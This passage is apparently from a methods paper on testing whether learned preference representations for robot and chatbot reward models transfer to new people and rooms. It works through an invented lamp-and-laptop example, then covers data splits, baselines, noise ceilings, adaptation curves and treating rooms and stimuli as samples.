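The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers collect several hundred answers from each of 40 people in ten rooms. In nine of the rooms a lamp stands beside the laptop, and in the tenth it stands somewhere else. Representation A stores the distance to the laptop. Representation B stores the distance to the lamp at full scale and the distance to the laptop at one-tenth scale.

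The researchers then recruit new people, who each give ten answers in the old rooms. The researchers fit a head to each new person's answers, starting its weights at zero and penalizing large ones. They keep all the heads fixed and test them in ten new rooms, where the lamp is never near the laptop.

| | A, old rooms | A, new rooms | B, old rooms | B, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 86% | 85% | 86% | 83% |
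| New people | 82% | 81% | 79% | 55% |

The usual test uses new answers from the people and rooms seen in training. The two representations tie at 86% on it. B also does well in new rooms for the people seen in training, because each of them gave dozens of answers in the tenth room. That was enough for the head to learn a large weight on B's faint encoding of laptop distance and none on the lamp.

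A new person's ten answers include, on average, only one from the tenth room, so the head relies on the lamp. Relying on the lamp works in nine of the ten old rooms, where B scores 82%, the same as A, but fails in the tenth, where B scores 55%. B's average is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 55, or about 79%. A study that tested new people in the old rooms would therefore find B three points behind A, a gap that is easy to attribute to chance.

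If the losses from new people and new rooms added up, A would score 86 − 4 − 1 = 81% when both are new, and it does. B would score 86 − 7 − 3 = 76%, but it scores 55%. This 21-point shortfall is the sign of overfitting, and researchers can calculate it only if they fill in all four cells.

### Splitting the data and freezing the model

Adding old and new tasks to the grid gives eight cells. Training may use only the cell where the people, rooms and tasks are all old. If researchers keep 80% of each for training, that cell holds 0.8³ = 51% of the answers, and the cell where all three are new holds 0.2³ = 0.8%. The all-new cell is the most informative but has the fewest answers, so researchers should plan to collect more there.

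Splitting the data by single answers is easier, but it rewards memorisation. In the synthetic data of Eldagla and colleagues, each user judged many pairs of responses to the same prompts, so a random split of the pairs would have put the same texts in the training and test data. A trained model could then have memorised which response wins, while an untrained baseline would have gained nothing. The researchers therefore held out whole prompts with all their responses. For the same reason, tests on robot data should hold out whole rooms with all their paths.

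Researchers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate without using the test people's data, and they can use a third group of people for this. Chance affects this choice too. In the tuning runs of Eldagla and colleagues, random starting values alone moved validation accuracy by about three points, whereas most settings differed by about 0.1. They gave every setting the same starting values, because otherwise they would have picked the run with the luckiest ones.

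For a new person, the researchers freeze the representation and refit only the head. Otherwise a good score might come mostly from what the model learned from that person rather than from earlier people. In a new room, they freeze the head too, because refitting it there could let B recover.

### Rivals, borrowed heads and planted rules

We learn little about a representation from an improvement over a weak baseline. We should therefore compare a new user's head with a single reward for all users, fitted to the same training data, and with a head on a general-purpose representation not adjusted with human answers. Each baseline should use whichever version works best, frozen or not, as Bobu and colleagues allowed in their simulations.

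A baseline can also be weak by accident. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code loaded the pretrained reward model without its scoring head, then used a column of numbers from an internal layer as the model's reward direction. Anyone who used that column as the baseline would have compared a personalised reward with something that was not a reward.

Eldagla and colleagues scored each person with another person's model head, which shows whether a gain is personal. A gain that remains after the swap can still be useful, but it doesn't justify asking every new owner for fifty answers.

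Random answers can also show whether a method finds preferences that don't exist. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each recorded choice with a probability of one half and fitted their model again. Accuracy on held-out choices was 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, so the method found no false preference. If a test scores well above 50% on such data, it is leaking information about the held-out choices.

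Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the embedding itself. A stricter control would plant them in people's answers, by asking a few participants to follow a rule such as always choosing the path that stays farther from the person's face. If the heads trained on those answers stay near 50% accuracy however many answers the participants give, the representation probably no longer encodes that distance.

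### How high a score could go

To find the noise ceiling, researchers can ask each person some of the questions twice. Suppose a person would choose option A with probability q. The chance of giving the same answer both times is

q² + (1 − q)²

and the best possible prediction is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If people repeat a share a of their answers, the ceiling lies between

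a and [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

The lower limit applies when some questions are perfectly clear and people answer the rest at random, and the upper limit applies when every question is equally hard. People repeated 88% of their answers to Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians, so the ceiling for predicting a person's answers to those questions is between 88% and 94%. If users of a chatbot repeated 70% of their choices, the ceiling would be between 70% and 82%, and a model that predicted 67% of their choices correctly might have little room to improve. The repeats should be days apart, because people who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are.

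Repeated questions can also reveal individual differences without any model. Let b be the chance that two different people give the same answer to a question. Then

a − b = 2 × (variance of q between people)

so the two rates are equal only if everybody has the same q. Suppose people repeat their own answers 90% of the time but agree with one another only 70% of the time. The best prediction for each person is then right at least 90% of the time, while a single answer for everybody is right at most 82% of the time. Personal heads could gain at least eight points. If both rates were 70%, they could gain nothing.

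This comparison would help explain why personal weights added nothing measurable on Community Alignment. It doesn't use the embedding, so a clear gap between a and b would mean that users differ and the model failed to capture the difference. It requires several people to judge the same pairs, and each of them to judge some pairs twice.

### The start and the plateau of the adaptation curve

An adaptation curve plots accuracy against the number of answers from a new person. Most published accuracy figures are single points on this curve. For example, the user study in *SIRL* fitted every head to 70 answers.

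If the head starts with the average weights of the training people, accuracy before the first answer measures how much the new person resembles them. If its weights start at zero, accuracy begins at 50%, and the early rise shows how easily a few answers identify the right features. The plateau, where further answers no longer improve accuracy, shows how much of this person's wishes the representation and the type of head can express.

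In the invented grid, B scores 55% for new people in new rooms after ten answers. After several hundred answers from the old rooms, a new person is in the same position as an old one, and B scores 83%. B therefore does poorly when it has few answers, but with enough of them it scores nearly as high as A.

A missing feature has the opposite effect. For the owner who minds hot coffee near her face, a frozen representation that omits the distance between the coffee and her face might reach 74% after ten answers and 75% after 500 (these numbers are also invented). A network that learns from the raw joint positions might reach 52% after ten answers and 85% after 500. Researchers who stopped at 50 answers would probably recommend the frozen representation, although it can never capture her preference well. The noise ceiling helps detect this because a plateau well below it means that either the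 representation or the head is too limited.

Eldagla and colleagues report one of the few curves from real people. The curve is highest before users give their first answer, when only the shared direction is in use, and is 0.3 to 1.2 points lower between five and 50 answers. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the users' resemblance to others. Fifty answers may also be too few to reach the plateau.

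### Behaviour in the new room

Because of causal confusion, a reward can predict a person's choices well and still lead to bad behaviour when a robot optimises it. The test should therefore end with the robot acting in a new room under the new person's reward, under a head borrowed from someone else, and under the single reward for everybody. The new person then compares the three results without knowing which is which.

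Neither the real-robot test of RAPL nor the volunteer study by Shenfeld and colleagues included behaviour based on another person's head, although such a comparison is feasible. If people prefer the behaviour from their own head 67% of the time, about 65 independent judgements give an 80% chance of distinguishing this preference rate from 50%. The study needs more judgements if only a few people supply them all.

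### People and rooms as samples

Psychologists met the same problem in research on language. A researcher who shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to a group of readers wants to learn about nouns and verbs in general. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herb Clark argued that the words are a sample, just as the readers are, and that the statistics have to allow for both. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that there are too many possible words and sentences for any study to list. There are also too many possible chatbot prompts and kitchens to list.

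Suppose n people all use the same m rooms, and researchers measure how many points one representation leads another by. The lead varies between people with variance P and between rooms with variance S, and E is the remaining variance for one person in one room. The standard error of the average lead is

√(P/n + S/m + E/(nm))

An analysis that treats only the people as a sample leaves out S/m. The next table uses invented standard deviations of 5 points between people, 5 between rooms and 10 for the remaining variation.

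| Design | Standard error, counting only people | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, one shared room | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 people, one shared room | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 people, the same 10 rooms | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 people, each in a different room | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Recruiting ten times as many people for the same room makes the result look three times as precise but hardly improves its actual precision. Giving each of the ten people a different room requires no extra answers and makes the simple analysis correct, because differences between rooms then appear as differences between people. But this design can't separate the two kinds of difference, so the grid still needs several people in each room.

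Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same pattern in simulated brain-imaging studies. With moderate differences between stimuli, the correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17% when 16 people saw 64 stimuli and by 67% when 64 people saw 16 stimuli. Of 100 published experiments they reviewed, 63 should have treated their stimuli as a sample. They knew of no original brain-imaging study that had treated both its stimuli and its participants as samples.

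Testing people and stimuli separately is not enough. As *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains, both tests can be significant when the correct combined test is not. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the separate tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's remedy combines the F statistic from the test over people, F₁, with the one from the test over stimuli, F₂:

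min F′ = F₁ · F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F1 and F2 are both 5, each is significant with 18 degrees of freedom, but their min F′ of 2.5 is not. The formula is conservative, and Forster and Dickinson found it too strict when stimuli differ little.

The *SIRL* study had ten participants, and its result for held-out people was F(1, 18) = 4.75. This gives a 95% confidence interval for SIRL's advantage of about 4% to 196% of the advantage that Bobu and colleagues measured. Even for other people at the same table, the true advantage could be almost nothing or twice as large as measured. The interval doesn't account for variation between rooms, which can't be estimated from a study in one room. If that variation had a standard deviation of half the average advantage, the interval would run from about −40% to 240%.

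Tal Yarkoni extends the argument beyond stimuli in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argues that a verbal claim and the statistical test behind it have to refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. The claim "this representation transfers to new people" refers to everyone who might own the robot, which is a much larger set than a test covers if it uses ten mostly technical young adults who all heard the same explanation of the same two features.

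Two papers dispute his diagnosis. *There is no generalizability crisis* argues that researchers cannot sample from the full range of ways to measure a psychological concept because nobody can define that range. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that general conclusions come from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings does not produce such a theory.

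Both objections affect the choice of test rooms. There is no list of all kitchens to draw from, and even twenty kitchens picked at random might all have the lamp beside the laptop. Researchers who suspect that a representation uses the lamp should move the lamp on purpose. They still need several rooms with the lamp moved, and several people in each, to know how much the result depends on the particular rooms and people they chose.
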